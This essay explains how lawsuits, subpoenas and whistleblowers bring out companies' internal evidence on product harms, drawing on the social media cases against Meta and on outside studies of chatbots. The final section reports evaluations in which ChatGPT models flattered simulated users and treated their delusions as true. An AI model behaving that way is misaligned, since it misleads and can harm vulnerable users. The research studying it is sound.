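# Court Discovery, Subpoenas and Whistleblowers as Evidence on the Harms of AI Products

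## How company evidence is forced into the open

Companies that make AI products have evidence about their products' effects that outsiders cannot collect. A chatbot's developer stores users' conversations, runs experiments on those users, decides when a new version is ready, and hears its staff's warnings. Outsiders can do public evaluations, in which they test the finished product and publish their method and results, and observational research, in which they compare people who use the product with people who do not. But to see the company's internal emails, chats, presentations, research reports and launch reviews, they need its consent or a way to obtain them without it.

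In the United States, there are three main ways to get internal evidence out of a company that won't release it. Someone who sues the company can use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and data and to answer questions under oath. A regulator can issue a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents or testimony, often before any lawsuit exists. An employee can also become a whistleblower and take the material out of the company. Many recent rulings on what technology companies must hand over come from lawsuits that injured users, school districts and states have brought against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube over social media's effects on young people.

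### From the server to the jury

In a hypothetical case, a product team at a chatbot company runs an A/B test, showing two versions of the assistant to randomly chosen users and comparing the results. A data scientist reports in a ten-slide presentation that the warmer, chattier version kept people talking longer and that more of its conversations set off the company's self-harm flag. The team launches that version anyway. A year later, the parents of a teenage user sue the company.

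Once the company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must stop deleting relevant records, including the slides, even if nobody has asked for them yet. Lawyers call this duty a litigation hold. *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* (Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the rules that govern this in US federal courts. Under Rule 37(e), if the company failed to take reasonable steps and nobody can restore or replace the lost data, the judge may order measures to repair the damage to the other side's case. The judge may impose harsher penalties, such as telling the jury to presume that the missing data was unfavorable to the company, only after finding that the company meant to deprive its opponent of the data.

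The parents' lawyers do not know that the slides exist. After the two sides meet to plan discovery, the lawyers send a written request under Rule 34. The request must describe what they want "with reasonable particularity", so they might ask for every experiment that compared versions of the assistant on time spent or on safety flags. The company has 30 days to answer, and if it objects, it must state whether it is withholding anything because of the objection. The lawyers can also ask to test or sample data, and can send up to 25 written questions that the company must answer under oath.

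The two sides then argue over how much the company must search and hand over. Rule 26 entitles each side to anything that is relevant to a claim or defence, not privileged, and proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, a court weighs the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, and whether the burden of the search outweighs its likely benefit. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Litigating Platform Design* (2025), a survey of discovery fights in ten technology cases, describes how mundane these disputes can be. Meta offered to search back to 2015 in general and to 2008 for particular features. The judge instead set the start date at 2006 for the Facebook news feed, 2009 for endless scroll and the Like button, and 2012 for everything else. YouTube wanted to search only its current chief executive's files, and the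 judge added his predecessor's. In a privacy suit against TikTok, the court accepted a one-day sample of part of a vast data set. These rulings matter because the parents' lawyers won't find out about documents the search misses, such as a data scientist's files that nobody searched, or slides that say "warmth" when the search term was "engagement".

Before the company hands over documents, its lawyers check them for privilege, the rule that lets a party withhold communications with its lawyers and work prepared for litigation. They must claim privilege openly and describe what they are withholding in enough detail for the other side to contest the claim. Privilege does not cover the ten slides, because a product team made them to decide on a launch. If the company's lawyers had commissioned the same experiment after the first threatening letter, the report might well have stayed hidden.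 Workday, a maker of hiring software, was able to withhold audits that it ran at its lawyers' direction.

The company now hands over the slides under a protective order, a court order that limits who may see material from discovery and how they may use it. Reagan (2012), in *Confidential Discovery*, a guide from the federal courts' research agency, explains that companies produce documents more willingly when doing so does not make them public. In a big case the judge often signs a blanket order that lets the company mark its own documents confidential in good faith. If somebody challenges a mark, the company has to show good cause, meaning a specific and serious injury from disclosure. A stricter mark, "attorneys' eyes only", would let the parents' lawyers read the slides but not show them to the parents. Without any order the parents could give the slides to a newspaper, though the public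 has no right to see discovery that nobody has filed in court. Judges enforce these orders. Reagan describes a suit against the drug maker Eli Lilly in which an expert witness arranged for a lawyer in a loosely related case to subpoena confidential files. The lawyer passed them to the press, and the courts ordered their return and barred further distribution.

The ten slides don't show whether a second test gave the same result, who read them, or why the team launched. The parents' lawyers ask the data scientist these questions in a deposition, which is sworn questioning outside court. Each side gets ten depositions of up to seven hours each unless the judge allows more. Lawyers may also depose the company itself, which must then send someone to testify to what it knows or can reasonably find out. The company's lawyer can object, but the witness still has to answer unless the lawyer is protecting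 privilege or a limit the court has set. According to Law360's *In re: Social Media Adolescent Addiction* case page, a federal judge in December 2025 refused to let Meta use privilege to block a former researcher's answers in advance.

The slides can become public when a lawyer files them in court. This typically happens when the parents use them as evidence to oppose the company's request for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on the ground that no real dispute of fact remains. The company may then ask the judge to seal the slides, which would keep them out of the public file. Good cause is usually no longer enough. Kuperman (2010), in *Case Law on Entering Protective Orders, Entering Sealing Orders*, a memo for the committee that drafts the federal rules, found that courts often demand compelling reasons. The Federal Judicial Center's *Sealing Court Records and Proceedings* says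 that where the public has a constitutional right of access, the judge must also tailor the sealing narrowly.

Companies still ask courts to seal their documents. In June 2026, the federal judge in the social media litigation called the number of Meta's sealing requests "shocking" and "ridiculous", according to Law360. In the parallel California state cases, several internal documents did not appear in open court until a summary judgment hearing in October 2025. Bloomberg Government covered the hearing in *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025).

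At trial, the judge decides whether the jury may see the slides. The rule against hearsay (out-of-court statements offered to prove that their content is true) usually doesn't exclude an employee's work memo when the company's opponent offers it. The data scientist testifies, the company's lawyers bring out what the slides omit, and experts argue about what the flag measures. Few documents reach this stage, because most lawsuits are settled or dismissed before trial.

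### Subpoenas and whistleblowers

A regulator can investigate on its own initiative, without a lawsuit. *Discovery as Regulation* (Zambrano, 2020) explains that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can demand information if it has only "reason to believe" that a company holds something relevant, and that a newspaper article can supply that reason. If the company refuses, the agency has to ask a court to enforce the demand, but companies almost never win. Subpoenas reach documents and testimony, and many agencies can also demand regular reports or carry out inspections. The public often does not see what the agency obtains unless the agency sues, settles or publishes. A regulator could have had the ten slides months before the parents sued, without the public knowing.

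A whistleblower's disclosure starts with one person's decision and is limited to what that person can open or remember. A data scientist, for example, could copy internal slides the week after a product launches, without a legal request, a dispute over relevance or a privilege review. But she chooses what to take, and the company gets no chance to add other evidence, such as a follow-up study by another team. She also chooses whether to give the files to an agency, a legislator or a reporter. Her legal protection depends on that choice, since US whistleblower statutes mostly protect reports to the government or to the employer, and do much less for someone who goes to the press.

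### What the evidence is evidence of

An internal company document can help show whether the product harms people, what the company knew, and what safer design it could have chosen.

Lawyers distinguish between general causation, which is whether a product can cause a kind of harm, and specific causation, which is whether it caused a particular person's harm. The ten slides are decent but limited evidence of general causation. Users were randomly assigned a version, so a large enough difference in flags must come from the version rather than from differences between the users. But a flag does not establish that anyone was injured, and comparing a warm chatbot with a cool one does not show what would have happened with no chatbot.

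The slides are weaker evidence in the parents' case. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 conversations with the cool version were flagged, and 15 of every 10,000 with the warm one. Ten of those 15 would have happened anyway, so the chance that the warm version accounts for any particular one is 5/15, or a third. In general, if a product multiplies a risk by R, it accounts for a share (R − 1)/R of the cases among its users, which is more than half only when R is above 2. A civil plaintiff has to show that causation is more likely than not, and some US courts have used this doubling of risk as a rule of thumb. The rule is crude, because the teenager's conversation logs (the stored record of what user and chatbot wrote to each other), her medical history and other events that month can make causation much more or less likely.

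The slides are close to ideal evidence of what the company knew, because they have a date, an author and a list of recipients. It is easy to mistake this for evidence of harm. An engineer's message calling the product addictive shows that the engineer believed it. If the belief came from a news story about an outside study, the message adds no evidence of harm beyond that study.

The slides are also evidence on whether a safer design was feasible, since the company had already built the cooler version and tried it on real users. Plaintiffs also look for safer designs in the versions of products released abroad. The Knight-Georgetown Institute points out that a foreign version with a safeguard undercuts the claim that the safeguard is impossible or too burdensome. The court in the social media litigation allowed discovery about TikTok in France and about YouTube in Britain, the European Union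 and Australia, but not worldwide.

### How far to trust a statement

The same statement about a company can have four different levels of evidentiary weight. The weakest is an allegation in a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. Lawyers may not invent allegations, but nobody has tested them yet, and a judge who lets the case proceed at this stage assumes they are true only for the sake of argument.

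A quotation from an internal document in a later filing is stronger evidence, because the document normally does contain those words, though one side chose which ones to quote. *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025) is one such filing, a brief in six school districts' cases against the social media companies. In November 2025, Law360 reported that school districts had accused Meta of clamping down on internal research that showed harm to young users. At a hearing in January 2026, according to Law360, the judge told the defence that the case posed "classic" factual disputes for a jury. This did not mean she agreed with the districts, since a judge who refuses summary judgment holds only that a reasonable jury could side with either party. In June, in the states' case against Meta, she mostly turned down such motions from both sides.

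Once a document has been an exhibit at trial, the opposing side has had the chance to cross-examine witnesses about it, introduce any missing pages and call experts, though jurors may still disbelieve it.

A finding by a jury or judge binds the parties. Juries mostly answer the questions on a verdict form without giving reasons, so a verdict against a social media company shows that the jurors held it liable but not which documents persuaded them. Some juries are only advisory, and the judge need not follow their verdict. Law360 reported that the states' case was heading for a trial with an advisory jury. Even a large settlement involves no finding by a judge or jury.

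### Whether lawsuits are worth it as a source

Wagner (2006), in *When All Else Fails*, argued that tort suits (civil claims for injury) are sometimes the only way to make products safer, because manufacturers conceal the information needed to judge the danger. For example, litigation over the Dalkon Shield, a faulty contraceptive device, led Congress to legislate, according to *The Omniscient Agency Myth*, an article from the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group. *Law as Source* (Shapira, 2018) examined how the press uses such information, through interviews with forty investigative reporters and an analysis of the winners of the Pulitzer Prize for investigative reporting from 1995 to 2015. It found that legal documents were crucial in more than half of the winning projects. An article on the study from GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, observes that lawsuits force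 information out of the powerful, whereas disclosure laws depend on what the powerful choose to volunteer.

Zambrano treats discovery as a private counterpart of the regulator's subpoena. He argues that when Congress leaves a statute's enforcement to private suits, plaintiffs need an investigator's powers, and that the cost of discovery should be compared with the cost of an agency's investigation. He cites a shareholder suit against Disney over a $140 million award to a departing executive. The court found Disney not liable, but discovery yielded 9,000 pages of transcripts, and Disney and several competitors rebuilt their governance because of what discovery revealed. Zambrano confines his theory to statutes. He leaves tort claims, the usual form of a suit like the parents', to later work, but grants that discovery in mass injury cases has much the same effects.

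Critics object that product liability lawsuits are expensive. Polinsky and Shavell (2010, *Harvard Law Review*) estimated that moving one dollar to the victim of a product accident takes more than a dollar in legal expenses on average. They concluded that product liability is often unwarranted, especially for widely sold products already subject to strong market forces and regulation. Their conclusion depends mostly on that condition, but markets and regulators can respond only to dangers they know about, and Wagner's argument concerns dangers that manufacturers have hidden from them.

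Discovery usually costs less than its reputation suggests. In the studies of federal cases that Zambrano reviews, more than half involved little or no discovery, and the median defendant spent 3.3% of the amount at stake on it. Fewer than 5% of cases had high discovery costs, but in those the share could reach 32% or more. A suit over an AI company's internal experiments would very likely be one of these expensive cases. *A Proposal to End Discovery Abuse* (2018), a law professor's defence of the system, adds that reliable evidence is very limited and that critics rarely count the benefits to the public.

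Court records are a skewed sample of harms because they depend on who sues, and this is probably the worse problem for anyone who wants to learn about harms in general. Discovery requires a plaintiff with a serious injury, a lawyer willing to fund years of work, and terms of service without an arbitration clause, which would send the dispute to a private forum. A death after months of conversation with a chatbot can meet those conditions, but a slight loss of sleep across fifty million users probably cannot, even if the total harm is larger.

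These discovery powers are also largely American. An article in ProMarket notes that litigants in the United States have more power to uncover facts than litigants anywhere else. Other common-law countries allow a much narrower exchange of documents, Zambrano reports, and in civil-law countries such as France a judge controls the process and the parties take no depositions. Parents in Paris with the same complaint about the same chatbot would be unlikely to get the ten slides through a French court, but they might get them through an American one, because a US statute (section 1782 of title 28) lets people involved in foreign proceedings seek discovery from companies in the United States.

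## What internal documents added in the social media cases

Researchers outside the companies had been studying adolescents' use of social media for about fifteen years before the first injury case reached a jury in 2026. How much discovery added depends on what they had already learned.

### What outside research had found

Most of the outside research is observational. In a federal survey of US high school students, frequent users of social media were 35% more likely than others to report persistent sadness, 21% more likely to have seriously considered suicide and 16% more likely to have planned it. One of the plaintiffs' experts, a pediatrician, cited these figures, according to the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025), a ruling on which experts could testify in the California cases. He acknowledged that when a survey measures sadness and social media use at a single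 point in time, it cannot show which causes the other. Sad teenagers may turn to social media, or each may worsen the other. The association is also modest. Even if it were entirely causal, frequent use would account for only about a quarter of the persistent sadness among frequent users (0.35/1.35).

Studies that follow the same teenagers over time can at least show whether heavy social media use came before distress. In *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment*, the school districts suing in federal court cite a 60% higher risk of "internalizing problems", such as anxiety and depression, among 14- to 17-year-olds who had spent three to six hours a day on social media a year earlier, and a 78% higher risk among those who had spent more than six. But something else, such as trouble at home, could cause both heavy use and later distress. Researchers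 who ran a similar study in Iceland warned that they did not know whether the link they found was causal, and that it might be too small to matter clinically.

Experts disagree about what this evidence shows. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in a 2024 report that the literature did not support the claim that social media changes adolescent health at the population level. Jean Twenge, a psychologist and expert for the plaintiffs, argues that the trends, correlations, follow-up studies and experiments together show a clear causal path from social media use to low well-being. Eva Telzer, a neuroscientist who is also an expert for the plaintiffs, co-wrote a 2025 article that described the associations as "inconclusive", but she testified that newer and more rigorous studies now show a causal link with depression.

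The best outside evidence on cause comes from experiments that randomly assign some users to deactivate their accounts. Around the 2018 US midterm elections, economists paid Facebook users to stay off the site for four weeks. More than 90% complied, and their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations compared with people who kept their accounts. Two larger trials followed in the autumn of 2020, with Meta's cooperation. Northeastern Global News reports that they enrolled nearly 20,000 Facebook users and 15,500 Instagram users, some of whom deactivated for six weeks and the rest for one. The six-week groups ended up in a slightly better mood, by about 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. A gain of 0.06 would move a person from the 50th percentile to roughly the 52nd.

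A small average effect can hide serious harm to a few people, and these experiments recruited adults, while the lawsuits concern minors. The experiments also removed the whole product at once, so they cannot show which part caused the harm. Section 230, a federal statute, protects companies from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiffs had to blame design features such as endless scrolling and notifications. The companies' lawyers asked Kara Bagot, a psychiatrist testifying for the plaintiffs, for a study in which two groups saw the same posts through different features. She could not name one offhand, but social media companies can run that comparison on their own users whenever they like.

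### Project Mercury

Of the internal studies revealed in discovery, a deactivation experiment called Project Mercury comes closest to direct evidence of harm. According to the school districts' brief, Meta's researchers designed it in late 2019. They planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and to compare them with people who carried on as usual. Working with the survey firm Nielsen, they would use questionnaires, Meta's activity logs and usage data from participants' phones to measure well-being, daily social contact, news consumption and political polarization. The researchers considered this design much better than those of studies from outside Meta.

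The districts quote a result from pilot tests, not from the month-long study. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and less comparing of themselves with others. The districts' account of Mercury gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the change, so readers can't tell from it whether Meta found a larger effect than the slight improvement in the published trials.

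Meta then halted the project, explaining internally that the "existing media narrative" about Facebook had biased participants' reports. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs, asked whether Meta could really attribute the whole effect to media conditioning. A staff member wrote that the study did show a causal impact on social comparison. Another worried that if the results were bad and Meta did not publish them, a leak would make the company look like the tobacco firms that kept what they knew about cigarettes to themselves. That remark is conditional and concerns publication rather than what the data showed, though it is often treated as a confession.

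Meta replied publicly that it stopped the study because the method was flawed, and that the plaintiffs had relied on cherry-picked quotes. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) adds that the underlying documents were not public at the time and that Meta had asked the court to strike them, objecting to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal.

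The objection about expectations is reasonable. Nobody can quit Facebook without knowing it, and someone who has read that Facebook is bad for people may report feeling better for that reason alone. The 2020 trials partly addressed this by having the comparison group deactivate too, for one week, and they still found an improvement. So the pilot was probably right about the direction of the effect, though the trials suggest the effect was small. Researchers also usually respond to a flawed pilot by fixing the main study, which Meta had already designed. In Meta's defence, it let outside academics run the longer trials that same autumn, although their findings on mood came out only in 2025.

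Mercury is stronger evidence about Meta's candor. In December 2020, about three months after the pilot results, Meta answered written questions from US senators. They asked whether it could determine if greater use of its platform by teenage girls had any correlation with signs of depression, and then asked the same about anxiety. Meta answered no both times. Even a flawed pilot makes a bare "no" misleading, though a defender could say that the pilot concerned people who quit Facebook and the senators had asked about girls. A plaintiff can establish that the answer was misleading without proving that Facebook causes depression.

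### User surveys, children and growth targets

Most of the other internal studies in the brief are surveys, some of them very large. The table lists the main ones as the districts describe them. "Problematic use" was Meta's term for what outsiders often call addiction. In severe cases, people very often felt guilt or a loss of control over their use, and it very often harmed their sleep, parenting, relationships or work.

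| Year | Whom Meta surveyed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 20,000 US Facebook users, matched to a month of their activity | 3.1% had severe problematic use and 55% mild |
| 2019 | 42,000 people in several countries | 12.5% had problematic use |
| 2019 | 30,000 Instagram users, in May and again in October | Teenagers had more bad experiences than adults in 11 of 18 areas |
| 2022 | More than 1,000 mental health clinicians | 85% of those in the US thought social media could be addictive |
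| 2023 | 4,000 US teenagers, over a school year | 37% used Instagram without paying much attention to their use; 28% had trouble controlling it |
| 2023 | 30,000 teenagers and 30,000 adults in 12 countries | About 40% of teenagers reported low attention to their use and 20% low control |

Meta's researchers had rewritten the questions and surveyed more countries, so the rise from 3.1% to 12.5% does not mean that problematic use quadrupled in a year. Some of the most alarming percentages also apply only to a subset of teenagers. In a survey of 2,503 users, 6% of the teenagers who had wanted to kill themselves said that the feeling began on Instagram. According to one internal presentation, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teen girls, but another has a narrower version, in which 32% of girls said that Instagram made them feel worse *when they already felt bad about their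 bodies*.

These surveys are observational research, so they don't support the claim that internal documents proved more than observational research did. They record what people believed about their own distress. A teenager who blames Instagram may be right, but she cannot know how she would have felt without it, and the surveys had no randomly chosen group of non-users to compare her with. The clinicians were also giving opinions about their patients.

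Meta had logs of how much people used its products, and outsiders had no comparable data. Many published studies rely instead on people's own estimates of how long they spend online, and the companies attacked the plaintiffs' experts for depending on those estimates. One internal Meta analysis counted more than 550,000 US teenagers who spent at least 28 hours a week on Instagram, and another found that 43.3% of teenagers opened it between midnight and 4 a.m. at least once a week, although logs of late-night use do not show what kept the teenagers awake.

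Some passages in the internal documents only repeated outside research. They show what Meta knew but add no evidence of harm beyond the published studies. In December 2020, a Meta data scientist wrote a summary that cited an experiment in which a one-month break from Facebook improved well-being. The experiment may well be the published four-week trial from 2018. Other employees wrote that "external research" suggested that comparing one's appearance with others' was a step towards body image problems.

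Casual messages are weaker evidence still. In the exchange that drew the most attention, one researcher called Instagram "a drug" and another replied that they were "basically pushers". The first researcher testified that she had meant this sarcastically, according to a Politico report cited in Briefly's news digest *Meta allegedly buried internal research on social media harms*. The rest of the conversation, about dopamine and mindless scrolling, reads as fairly earnest, but a jury could reasonably believe her.

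The documents leave much less room for dispute about the company's aims. Meta calculated that a user who joined Facebook at 13 would bring in about $350 over a lifetime, more than one who joined later in the teens, and concluded that it should "acquire teens as young as possible". Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, suggested making the time teenagers spent the top goal for 2017. One plan was to win over whole high schools, partly by aiming notifications at particular schools. When Meta was preparing Facebook Live, a tool for broadcasting video, Zuckerberg warned that notifying parents and teachers would "probably ruin the product from the start". Meta began requiring parental permission for users under 16 in 2025, nine years after the launch.

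The documents also discuss children below the official minimum age of 13. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that the plaintiff's lawyers at the first Los Angeles trial showed the jury a memo stating that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps. Another document advised that to "win big with teens" the company had to bring them in as "tweens". Producing the first figure required some way of identifying 11-year-olds' use of Instagram. Both documents make it hard to argue that the company had not thought about users that young.

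The documents also link particular features to how much people use the platforms. According to the districts, Facebook users spent 40% more time in the app each day after Meta replaced its chronological feed with one ranked by an algorithm. In the first half of 2021, the company released more than 100 product changes, 17 of which made its platforms less safe by its own measures. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), from researchers at Harvard, uses leaked files to describe an internal project to make the number of "likes" on a post less visible. It also matches 19 leaked studies to the gaps in evidence that the US Surgeon General had listed.

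A plaintiff who blames design has to show that the design increased use and that the use caused harm. Internal documents are better evidence on the first point than any published study, but the plaintiffs still relied mainly on outside science for the second, as the dispute over their expert witnesses showed.

### What the judges let experts say

Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the California state cases, ruled on the plaintiffs' experts on September 22, 2025. The companies had asked her to exclude all eleven experts on general causation. She let ten testify, Bronstad (2025) reported in *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs’ Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases*. Under California law, a judge decides only whether an expert's method and material could support the opinion, not whether the opinion is right. An expert may conclude that a product causes harm even if no single study states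 that conclusion.

The opinions that she admitted rest mostly on published research. Gary Goldfield searched five years of literature for meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. He then applied the Bradford Hill criteria, nine considerations that epidemiologists use to judge whether an association is causal, such as its strength, its consistency and whether the supposed cause came first. He said the companies' documents were consistent with his conclusions. Drew Cingel, a communication researcher, also found the companies' own studies consistent with the literature and offered them as further support.

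The companies argued that experts should not rely on internal documents, which had not been peer reviewed. Kuhl disagreed, reasoning that an expert on a drug's side effects would consult the manufacturer's records and an expert on social media may do the same. The documents helped fill at least one gap in the literature. Cingel cited no scientific article on the mental health effects of "ephemeral" posts, which disappear after a while, but Kuhl let him give an opinion on them because he drew on company documents and research on adolescent development.

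Two other witnesses had inside knowledge of Meta but could not give expert opinions on causation. Lotte Rubaek, a Danish psychologist who treats adolescents who harm themselves, had sat on Meta's expert board on suicide and self-injury. She had not systematically reviewed the literature, and Kuhl excluded her opinions on general causation. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, could testify about what he saw at the company and about how design features encourage excessive use, but not as an expert that social media causes depression or eating disorders.

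Kuhl also limited what scientists could say about the companies' state of mind. Goldfield may not tell a jury that the companies "knew or should have known" of the risks, and Bagot may not give an opinion on their knowledge or intent. Kuhl set these limits for Goldfield and Bagot, not for all ten experts, but her reason would apply more widely. Scientists have no special skill in judging what executives knew or intended, so jurors have to judge the emails themselves.

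The ruling is least convincing on how to separate design from content. Many of the studies found harm without recording what teenagers had been looking at, and Kuhl took this as a sign that the harm came from design features common to the platforms. But content can still affect the results of a study that doesn't record it. If a third of the posts in a feed were distressing, such a study would find harm without showing whether the posts or the endless scrolling had caused it. An internal test that kept the posts the same and changed one feature would be much better evidence.

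In the federal cases, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers has mostly ruled for the plaintiffs on expert testimony too. In February 2026 she refused to block six experts on the disruption and costs that social media allegedly caused in schools, as Eslinger (2026) reported in *Social Media Cos. Can't Nix Experts In Schools' Health Trial*. Their testimony was for a Kentucky school district's bellwether trial, an early trial chosen to show how similar cases may turn out. On March 30 she barred the companies from presenting expert testimony in that trial that social media is not harmful for children, according to Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026). In July she let the states' damages expert testify against Meta, Law360 reported.

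Three attorneys at the defence firm Hollingsworth LLP argue that Judge Gonzalez Rogers admitted too much expert testimony. The firm's *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026) summarizes their article. A 2023 amendment to Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony, stressed that the judge, not the jury, must decide whether an expert's method is reliable enough. The attorneys contend that Gonzalez Rogers left that question to the jury. They set out the companies' complaints that the plaintiffs' experts relied on general research about social media, stretched its findings, neglected other explanations, and did not reliably tie harms to specific features. They contrast her rulings with two recent product cases, over Sig Sauer pistols and the blood pressure drug valsartan, in which courts excluded experts after closer scrutiny.

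The complaint about specific features is fair, because the published research on them is limited. But the companies are partly responsible, since they control the features and the data that a better study would need. It would be odd if a company could defeat a claim by pointing to the lack of research that only it could do. That is a reason to make companies disclose their internal experiments, but it does not justify treating general studies as if they had isolated the effect of one feature.

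### The verdicts and the settlement

A 20-year-old Californian known as Kaley brought the first of these cases to reach a verdict on addictive design. She said she had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded her $6 million, 70% of it from Meta and the rest from Google, which owns YouTube. Snap and TikTok had settled with her before the trial. The jurors were not unanimous, but California does not require unanimity in civil cases. Google said it would appeal, and Meta said it was weighing its options.

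Over five weeks the jurors saw the internal documents about tweens and heard from Zuckerberg, engineers, therapists and Kaley herself. The companies pointed to medical records that indicated abuse at home, and noted that her own therapist had never recorded social media use as a factor in her problems. According to Michigan Public, the jurors had to decide whether her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her illness and whether the platforms' defective design was responsible, but not whether the companies had created the illness. This is easier to prove than a claim that social media was the main cause. Proving it also depends heavily on evidence about one person, which a survey of 42,000 people or an email about growth can't supply.

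The jurors gave no reasons, but half of the $6 million they awarded was punitive damages, which California allows only when a plaintiff has proved malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Studies of teenagers' moods cannot prove any of those, so the jurors must have accepted some evidence about the companies' conduct and state of mind, most likely the internal documents and the executives' testimony about them. The other $3 million was compensation, for which the jurors also had to accept that the design had harmed Kaley. They may have reached that conclusion because of the experts' testimony, Kaley's own testimony or anger at the documents.

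The New Mexico case, which ended a day earlier, required much less scientific evidence. A jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million after finding that it had broken the state's consumer protection laws by misleading consumers about safety and failing to protect young users from predators. A state can show that a company misled people by comparing the company's public statements with what its staff knew, without having to prove that Instagram causes depression. In a second phase, due to begin in May, a judge was to consider whether Meta had created a public nuisance and should pay more towards measures to undo the harm.

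The largest sum came from a settlement reached before any verdict. Legal Tech News' *29 States Head to Trial Against Meta* (2026) reported that 29 states got past summary judgment in their case against Meta at the end of June. A trial involving four of them opened in Oakland in August. Meta settled with 47 states on August 26, after Béjar had testified and just after Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun testifying. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) put the sum at $17 billion over ten years, subject to the court's approval. Meta's figure was $18 billion, apparently because it included a large award for Texas. About 30% of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar safety features and paying the same amount between them. Meta also agreed to daily time limits for children, an end to push notifications during school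 hours, limits on "like" counts, and an independent auditor.

Meta had good reason to settle whether or not its products cause depression, so the $17 billion doesn't measure how much harm the documents proved. The states accused Meta of deceiving the public and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent, as well as designing addictive products. Meta, which had $201 billion in revenue in 2025, had told the court that the penalties could in theory reach $1.4 trillion, though legal experts thought that unlikely if not impossible. Settling also meant that Zuckerberg did not have to testify.

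### Whether the documents proved more than the studies

Some advocates believe that the internal research has settled the scientific question. *Mountains of Evidence*, published by After Babel, a newsletter that campaigns against children's use of social media, points to a catalogue of 31 internal Meta studies. It claims that in the most incriminating one, an experiment, Meta's researchers concluded that social media harms mental health. This appears to be Mercury, a one-week pilot with no published sample size, which is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The larger trials that outsiders ran in 2020 are better evidence, and they found a slight improvement in adults who temporarily stopped using the platforms.

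On general causation, the internal documents were consistent with the published research, added some large surveys of the same kind, and filled a few gaps, but they did not prove more than the research did. Kuhl could still have admitted most of the same opinions on causation without the incriminating emails, because the experts had based those opinions on meta-analyses and follow-up studies. Without that research, the plaintiffs would have been left with the emails and witnesses like Béjar, whom she did not allow to testify as an expert that social media causes mental illness.

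The documents proved a great deal about what the companies knew, what they wanted from teenagers and how their features increased use, while outside research had almost nothing to offer on these subjects. This changed the cases because claims of deception and demands for punitive damages depend on those facts. The Mercury study might have proved as much about causation if it had been finished, running for the full month with the logs attached and teenagers among its participants.

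## What public evaluations and outside studies show about AI harms

Researchers who study chatbots can test the product directly, which gives them an advantage over those who study social media. An outsider cannot see what Instagram shows a particular 14-year-old, but anyone with an account can write to ChatGPT as a distressed teenager would and record the replies. Outsiders therefore know a lot about how chatbots behave but much less about what that behavior does to people.

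### Tests with simulated users

In a typical public evaluation of user harm, one AI model plays a troubled user, the chatbot replies, and a person or another model grades the replies. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues ran 56 such conversations with ChatGPT, each 20 turns long. They used 14 opening messages, on themes such as vaccine conspiracies and delusions of grandeur, and tested GPT-4o and its successor, GPT-5. Two research assistants marked each reply for good behavior, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and bad behavior, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

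Half of the conversations took place in the ordinary chat window, where research assistants pasted in the messages by hand. Researchers usually test through the API, a connection for software developers, because a program can then send all the messages. OpenAI offers API versions that should behave like the chat product, but in this study they didn't. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behavior through the API as in the chat window, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 differed less, and in the opposite direction, so testers can't apply one standard correction to make API results match the chat window.

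The models also change without notice. In August 2025, an earlier benchmark found about ten times as much bad behavior as good in GPT-5's API version. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same version in October, they found roughly the reverse. Their most useful result is probably from the chat window, where GPT-5 showed about a third as much bad behavior as GPT-4o but still flattered the user almost once per reply.

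Simulated users are not very realistic. One told ChatGPT that it was phoning a crisis line, then riding in an ambulance, then arriving at the hospital, and it kept typing throughout. ChatGPT responded encouragingly. Simulated conversations are also short. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) scores whether companion chatbots recognize how much danger a user is in. It ends conversations at 20 turns because most pilot conversations had settled into a pattern by about the fifteenth. Conversations with real users may not settle that early, since they can go on for hundreds of messages.

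A bad score on an evaluation also doesn't prove that a model harms people. In the experiment behind *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, after talking to an ordinary AI model, a deliberately sycophantic one or no model. Even the ordinary model slanted its advice towards what people were already inclined to do. Yet people who talked to it made less polarized choices on average than people who had no chat. This reduction was statistically significant in ten of the 30 tasks, and the ordinary model made choices significantly more polarized in only one. Most of these tasks were standard problems from economics, so the result is weak evidence about how flattery affects people with delusions. But it means researchers can't assume flattery has the effect they fear.

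### Conversations that users donated

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the conversations of 19 people who believe that a chatbot harmed them. These users or their families gave the researchers the logs, many of them through a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. The researchers wrote 28 codes for things that users and chatbots do and had an AI model apply them to every message. They checked 560 of the model's decisions by hand, and the model matched the human majority 78% of the time.

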